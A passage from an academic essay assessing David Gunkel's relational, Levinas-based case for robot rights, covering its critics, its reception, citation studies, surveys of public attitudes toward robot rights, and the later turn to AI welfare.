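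Danaher defended a view called ethical behaviourism in 2020. As Barrow explains it, a robot doesn't need any particular inner property to have moral status, as long as it behaves like something that has the property. Danaher and Gunkel both set aside what goes on inside the robot, but Danaher offers a test that any observer can apply, even to a robot that nobody has met or likes. Gunkel rejects such tests. They would also disagree about the PackBot, which soldiers mourn even though it doesn't behave much like a creature with moral status.

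### Can a robot be an Other?

Gunkel acknowledges that Levinas's Other is a human being. To apply Levinas's ethics to robots, he draws on Matthew Calarco, a philosopher who had extended it to animals in *Zoographies* (2008). Calarco argues that Levinas's own reasoning doesn't justify restricting the Other to humans, because if I have to respond before I know what I am facing, I can't first check whether it is human. Gunkel concludes in *The Machine Question* that "anything might take on a face".

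This is a good argument against excluding robots by definition, but it shows only that a robot might take on a face and gives no reason to think that any robot does. Levinas's account makes such a robot harder to find, because he ties the face closely to mortality. If a manufacturer keeps a copy of a robot's memory and can replace its body, as Bryson recommends, the robot is not exposed to death as a person is. Dropping mortality from the account would leave unexplained what I should do in response to the robot's face, while keeping it would make moral status depend on a property, which the relational approach is meant to avoid.

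Other readers of Levinas have also resisted the extension. Mersch, in *Countenance—Mask—Avatar*, denies that the face is "an image that can be animated at will", a description that fits the face of a social robot. Toivakainen, in *Machines and the face of ethics*, argues that Gunkel and Lucas Introna, who also wrote about the ethics of artefacts, distort our understanding of our relation to such objects.

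Gamez (2022), the most interesting of these critics, shares Gunkel's starting point. In *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics*, he supports what he calls a "normativity-first" ethics. He argues that Gunkel's version would have to be more faithful to Levinas to succeed, and that a more faithful version would have undesirable consequences under digital and surveillance capitalism. For Levinas, my responsibility is unlimited and I can't pass it on to anyone else. To give my own example, a company that sold companion robots and recorded what people told them would profit from customers who felt this responsibility toward the robots.

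Gamez would rather work on an ethics of design that aims to change our shared moral life. His objection shows that Gunkel's account offers no way to distinguish the call of an Other from a sales technique, though it doesn't prove that a robot can't be an Other.

### Is this still a case for robot rights?

By this point Gunkel has a case against ruling robots out, which is less than he promised in the preface. He doesn't identify any robot that has a right or specify what kind of right it would be, and part of the last chapter is called "Ethics Beyond Rights".

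Gunkel also wrote in 2018, incorrectly, that the word "rights" is absent from Levinas's published work. Levinas included an essay titled "The Rights of Man and the Rights of the Other" in *Outside the Subject* in 1987, and *Alterity and Transcendence* contains two more essays with "rights" in their titles. In the 1984 essay, he writes that the right of man "takes on meaning only in the other". In the 1989 essay, he discusses the rights to life and to work, and asks why there shouldn't be a right to weekends and paid vacations.

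The correction partly helps Gunkel. Levinas connects the face directly with rights, since the Other's exposure gives them a right over me from which I am never released. In Hohfeld's terms, the Other has a claim and I have the corresponding duty. If Gunkel could show that a robot has a face, he would have an argument for at least one robot right and would not need to go beyond rights. But Levinas always writes of the rights of "the other man", so the argument depends on extending his account beyond humans, a step Gunkel takes from Calarco.

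Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's more practical answer in the 2025 chapter is that the roles of robots and AI in human society should determine their moral and legal standing. This would suit the laws that let delivery robots use crosswalks, but it has little to do with Levinas, because a delivery robot has a role in society even if nobody feels that it is asking anything of them.

### Three test cases

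Jibo was a home robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. When the company went bankrupt, many owners wrote farewell letters. Jibo could have moral status under the relational approach even if it felt nothing, but not under the properties approach.

Sætra asks why the same wouldn't apply to a child's security blanket, or to the volleyball the castaway befriends in *Cast Away*. He also asks which robots would qualify. If only actual relationships count, I have duties to my own Paro but not to the identical one next to it. If a possible relationship is enough, then every Paro qualifies, but because of a property they all share.

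Gunkel could accept that only actual relationships count, since people do feel they owe more to their own dog than to a stranger's. It is harder for him to say who is wronged when someone smashes a robot. An owner's grief is a good reason not to smash her Jibo, but Darling can give that reason too. Gunkel needs to show that Jibo itself has a claim on us, and the letters show only that its owners felt as if it did.

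If an animal is in pain in a shed that nobody visits, then on the properties approach its pain is enough to give it moral status. Barrow argues that on a relational account nobody would have a reason not to kill it, because nobody relates to it.

The best reply would draw on Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's criticism of industrial farming, which they accuse of "defacing" animals by turning them into raw material. But a pig farmer already has a relationship with his pigs, as an owner of raw material. A critic who says he should have a different one has to explain what he is ignoring, and the obvious answer is that pigs suffer. Coeckelbergh has suggested elsewhere that we could imagine having a relationship with distant beings, but we would need a reason to imagine one with the pig and not with the feeding machine. This case is the most damaging of the three because protecting neglected beings was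 one of the main attractions of the approach.

A brother and sister inherit their mother's companion robot. The sister talks to it every day and thinks it would be wrong to switch it off. The brother wants to sell it for parts. Barrow objects that both are right on Gunkel's view, so neither learns what to do. Coeckelbergh's appeal to social facts would help if their society had already decided how to treat such robots, but people mostly argue about cases it hasn't decided.

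Levinas has a better answer, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not use in their chapter. He says that my responsibility to one person is unlimited, but that there is always a third person to whom I am also responsible. I then have to compare people who are each incomparable, and that requires justice, laws, institutions and knowledge. A judge deciding between the brother and sister would want to know what each stood to lose, and whether the robot stood to lose anything, which is a question about the robot's properties.

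## Reviews, opposition and the growth of a research area

The first reviewers of *Robot Rights* were gentler than the philosophers who later criticised its last chapter in detail. In *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, a review for Times Higher Education, Devlin (2019) called the book "a compelling read", praised its definitions and endnotes, and found no faults. Ignas Kalpokas, in his LSE review, was almost as positive, though he thought that Gunkel had left the question "essentially unsolved", as Gunkel admits, and that readers would need to do "some intellectual DIY". Ginszt mostly summarised the book and called it objective.

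The reviewers agree that Gunkel surveys other people's positions usefully but gives no final answer. They disagree about the last chapter. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, written for a journal of art and science, treats it as the book's main contribution, though a hard read for anyone new to Levinas. Kalpokas objected that a human still has to have the encounter, so the approach remains anthropocentric. Sætra later developed the same objection at length.

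Only the Leonardo reviewer noted that Gunkel says little about the law and commerce surrounding robots such as humanoid care robots, which may affect the privacy of the vulnerable people who live with them. This omission matters more than the reviewer suggests, because Gunkel's most convincing examples of robot rights are legal ones. The chapter on Levinas would not help a nursing home that wanted to know who may see what its robots record. None of the four reviewers questioned the grid of four positions.

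### Birhane and van Dijk's objection

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk reject the whole debate, arguing that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

Birhane and van Dijk start from what it is to be human. Many AI researchers have thought of the mind as something like software, which a machine could in principle run. Birhane and van Dijk accept that the case for robot rights makes sense on this assumption, but they reject the assumption. Following the phenomenologists, philosophers who start from lived experience, they hold that a human being is a living body that makes sense of its surroundings by acting in them among other people. A skateboarder, for example, may see a park bench as something to ride on, while someone with nowhere to sleep may see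 it as a bed. They regard technology as part of human activity, much as a cane extends a blind person's body, so in their view a robot is more like the cane than the person holding it.

Birhane and van Dijk agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first, but they object to her word "slave" because robots were never human and so cannot be dehumanised. They explain what is wrong with treating robots as slaves through Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger. The stranger was an actor and came to no harm, but some participants were badly shaken by what they thought they had done. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor. If anyone suffers, it is the person who has learned to behave like a slave owner, or perhaps society. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had already run a version of the experiment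 with a robot in 2005. Harris reports that the participants showed compassion for the robot, yet all went on to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them to.

Birhane and van Dijk credit Gunkel with never relying on imaginary sentient machines. But they see no reason to think social robots raise moral questions that industrial robots do not. People can love an espresso machine too, and looking after it may be a way of respecting whoever made it or gave it to them.

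They also object to his comparison between robots and people treated as less than human, such as slaves and women. They say that treatment was wrong because it made people into instruments, and a robot is a prime example of an instrument, so putting robots on the list demeans the people on it. This is a fair complaint about the rhetoric. Gunkel could still say that past exclusions give us a reason to check our present ones, but past exclusions don't show that excluding robots is a mistake.

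The main argument has two weaknesses. It cannot rule out legal rights for robots on the ground that they lack lived experience, because corporations lack it too and still hold legal rights. As an argument about moral status, it looks like a version of the properties approach in which the property is lived, embodied experience. Birhane and van Dijk say that animals qualify but leave the reasons for another occasion. The disagreement is then about whether a machine could ever have such experience, which they doubt. They also call the intelligent machine "a fantasy idea", a claim that is much less plausible now, although a machine could be very intelligent without experiencing anything.

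*Debunking Robot Rights*, a later talk by van Dijk, Birhane and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, added ethical and legal grounds to the metaphysical one and drew on critical race studies as well as phenomenology.

### Is the debate a distraction?

Birhane and van Dijk also argue that debating the rights of imaginary machines takes attention away from people whom real ones are harming, an argument that would hold even if a machine could have experiences. Their examples include software that predicts crime or reoffending and is biased against black people, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps its owner's home, and the badly paid workers who label the data used to train AI systems. Birhane and van Dijk made the same case to general readers in *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, published in Noema magazine.

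Their best example comes from Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, who described in October 2019 how a delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road and onto the pavement. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights "is like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Gunkel had partly answered this in advance. Devlin quotes his remark in the book that debating robot rights need not "take anything away from human beings". In his 2020 essay, Gunkel recalled that a photograph he posted on Twitter of himself with a "Robot Rights Now" sign immediately divided people. He mentioned that Floridi and Bryson thought the subject a waste of time, and replied that how we think about it will have lasting consequences for people as well as machines.

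OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* answers the objection more directly. It argues that democratic politics, rather than scholars, should decide which problems deserve attention. It also rejects the idea that rights for one group must come at the expense of another's, arguing that human rights have developed largely by adding new holders and that courts can settle the resulting conflicts.

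But the history of human rights does not answer the worry about distraction. A country can recognise a new right without repealing an old one, whereas a researcher who spends a year on robot rights does not spend it on predictive policing. However, Birhane and van Dijk lack evidence that the diversion is large. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, searched five databases and found only 294 relevant publications, going back to 1988. Robots like Sophia have certainly had a lot of press coverage, but publicists and journalists are more responsible for that than philosophers are.

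Ackerman's case can also support either side of the debate over robot rights. To keep ramps clear, a city has to decide how far a delivery robot's privilege of using the pavement extends. Someone who asked which rights the robots had, and who benefited from them, would be on Ackerman's side. The question becomes a distraction when people treat the privilege as owed to the robot, because they then forget the company that profits from it.

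Joshua Gellers, an American political scientist, goes further and argues that rights for non-humans are part of justice. His *Earth system law and the legal status of non-humans in the Anthropocene* compares court cases about the rights of nature in Ecuador, Colombia and India, and concludes that the law can recognise both natural things and artefacts as legal subjects. The cases support this conclusion better for natural things than for artefacts. Rights for a river can protect the people who live beside it from a company that pollutes it, while rights for a delivery robot might protect the company that owns it.

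### Did the book create the field?

Harris offers the best evidence on how much Gunkel influenced other scholars. Gunkel wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 270 publications that Harris searched, and 73 of the other 256 (28.5%) mention him. That share is slightly lower than Floridi's (30.0%) and higher than those of the philosophers Nick Bostrom (26.6%) and Coeckelbergh (24.6%). About as many publications (71) mention Isaac Asimov.

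These figures measure Gunkel's reputation in the field rather than the effect of *Robot Rights*. Harris searched for a surname and did not check each result, so an article counts whether it discusses the 2018 book or cites a 2012 work in passing. The publications in his sample came from a search that he and Anthis ran in August and September 2020, less than two years after the book appeared, and many are older than the book.

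The timing of the field's growth is a bigger problem for the claim that the book created the field. Harris and Anthis found that the number of publications was growing exponentially, and Harris dates the start of that growth to between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Gunkel published his first article on the subject in 2006.

Harris considers several other causes of the growth. Robots and AI were becoming more common, but industrial robot installations grew only linearly in the 2010s, and computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before the field took off. News stories probably helped, but the first one that several publications mention dates from 2006, and a news story should produce a spike rather than a long exponential rise. Academic publishing as a whole was also growing exponentially, which may explain a good part of the increase. Harris thinks the early authors in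 each strand of the literature, including Gunkel, may have encouraged others by showing that the topic was respectable to publish on, and suggests interviewing later authors to check this.

A comparison with Johnny Søraker suggests that Gunkel contributed persistence. Søraker published "A Relational Theory of Moral Status" in 2006, the same year as Gunkel's first article, and argued that information technology could have moral status in very special circumstances. Harris found Søraker's name in three publications, whereas Gunkel kept returning to the subject for more than a decade. Harris notes that many individual works by persistent authors like Gunkel attracted little attention at first, and that their influence built up over time.

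The book was also useful because it brought together a scattered literature. Harris describes researchers who often seemed unaware of each other. For instance, the four main writers on legal rights for machines between 1981 and 1992 did not cite one another. Gunkel's long review put lawyers, roboticists and philosophers into one scheme, and Harris and Anthis call it the most thorough available. But authors had begun citing earlier work more regularly by the mid-2010s, so the book sped up a change that was already under way.

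Gunkel had less success winning people over to his own approach. Harris and Anthis classified 23 of the 294 publications they reviewed, or 8%, as mainly social-relational, and several of those were by Gunkel or Coeckelbergh.

### What followed

Gellers published the next book on the subject, *Rights for Robots*, in 2020. He compares legal cases on the rights of animals and nature from around the world and interviews leading roboticists. Harris highlights his distinction between two kinds of environmental ethics: biocentrism, which values living things and so excludes machines, and ecocentrism, which values whole ecosystems, including their nonliving parts, and so might include machines. Gellers therefore fills some of the legal gap that the Leonardo reviewer noticed without having to decide whether a robot has a face.

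A journal collection followed in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. Its editorial, *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022), introduces fifteen essays on legal personality, public opinion, suffering and relational ethics. The title comes from Christopher Stone's argument for giving trees legal standing. Several contributors look for a status between person and thing. Mocanu proposes degrees of legal personhood, while Navon draws on Maimonides's writings on slavery and focuses on the master's duties. Mamak asks what happens when concern for a robot conflicts with the legal duty to save a human being.

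The collection shows that the subject had attracted lawyers, psychologists and philosophers from several countries. It is weaker evidence that the relational approach had gained support, since two of the three editors were its main proponents. To their credit, the editors included Sætra's critique and two studies whose results are awkward for the approach.

In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel develops his objection to sorting everything into persons and property. He argues that robots fit neither category and that we should rethink the categories. This moves the argument from rights to classification, and it is easier to defend than the claim that a robot could be an Other, because the law already has trouble classifying corporations and animals, for example.

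By then he was also arguing with philosophers who defend AI rights on other grounds. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, restates an argument that he and Mara Garza made in 2015. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs would not differ from us in any relevant respect, so they would deserve similar consideration. Schwitzgebel likes the argument because it leaves open which respects are relevant. A relationalist could therefore accept it, by counting relationships among them and imagining an AI with the same relationships as a human being.

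### Two studies of public attitudes

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested whether interacting with an AI system changes the moral standing people attribute to it. They used a system that paints pictures, and treated the pictures as its "face". Forty-five people helped them choose ten pictures that were hard to identify as the work of a human or a machine. Then 140 others priced the pictures at between $0 and $10,000 and rated the system's mental capacities on a scale from 0 to 4. Some priced the pictures first, and others rated the system first.

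Seeing the pictures first made no significant difference to the ratings. People who had seen them gave the system 1.74 for agency (abilities such as planning and self-control) and 0.42 for experience (such as feeling pain or pleasure). Those who had not yet seen them gave it 1.97 for agency and 0.25 for experience.

In a second experiment with 263 people, the researchers also showed participants what others had supposedly thought the pictures were worth, tripling the figures for one group and dividing them by three for another. This time participants also rated statements, including one that the system "deserves moral consideration". The average rating was 1.17 out of 4 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

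In the first experiment, people who priced the pictures before thinking about the system's mind valued them at $3,244 on average, while people who thought about its mind first valued them at $2,149. Gunkel says that we respond first and attribute properties afterwards. Here, thinking about properties changed the response, and Lima and colleagues suggest that properties and relations may be intertwined.

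I don't expect the study to change Gunkel's mind much, and it shouldn't. Pricing a picture is very different from being confronted by an Other, as Lima and colleagues more or less concede, and the first experiment had too few participants to detect anything smaller than a medium-sized effect.

People's ratings of a system also bear on only one of the two ideas that Gunkel combines. They are evidence about moral status if people create that status by recognising it. But if the moral demand comes from the Other, as Levinas thought, people could still owe something to a system they gave the lowest rating.

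In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks surveyed 439 people (200 in the United States, 97 in Europe and 142 in Asia). Respondents rated 20 possible rights for robots on a seven-point scale. The researchers adapted most of these rights from human rights treaties and a draft declaration on animal rights. The right to food, for example, became a right to recharge.

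Respondents were fairly willing to grant rights that suit a machine, such as access to energy, updates and freedom from abuse (an average of 5.02), but less willing to grant social and political rights such as voting, owning property and earning fair wages (3.47). This supports Gunkel's point that robot rights need not mean the whole set of human rights, since ordinary people already distinguish between the two kinds.

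The researchers also sorted respondents by their attitudes:

| View of future robots | People | Rights suited to machines | Social and political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be able to think and feel | 99 | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| More likely to think than to feel | 245 | 5.19 | 3.34 |
| Will remain machines | 93 | 3.32 | 1.84 |

In a survey by De Graaf and colleagues, people who expected robots to have greater mental capacities were willing to grant them more rights, as the properties approach would predict. But the survey was a poor test of the relational approach, because nearly all of the 21 possible reasons it listed for granting rights were about what robots can do, such as feel pain, learn or use language. None was about people growing attached to a robot or living with one.

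### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Relationalists now argue with each other as well as with their critics. Puzio proposed a more deeply relational ethics, Gellers replied with a commentary called "Not Ecological Enough", and Puzio defended the proposal in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* (2024). Gunkel and Coeckelbergh restated their position in their 2025 chapter.

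Much of the attention has shifted from robots to AI systems without bodies, and from rights to welfare. Research on AI welfare mostly follows the properties approach. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that some AI systems may realistically be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for signs of both. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) examines what AI researchers and the public believe about whether such systems have experiences. It cites work from the older robot rights debate, including Bryson's paper on robots as slaves and Birhane and van Dijk's attack on robot rights.

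Gunkel's objection about other minds applies here too, because a language model that has learned from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. But the researchers can respond by looking for better evidence, including evidence from inside the system, whereas under the relational approach there is nothing for them to look for.

The two approaches would also give a company different advice about retiring a chatbot that many people are fond of. A welfare researcher would ask whether retiring it could harm the system. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would start with the chatbot's place in its users' lives, which is easier to find out and may be reason enough to warn them in advance.
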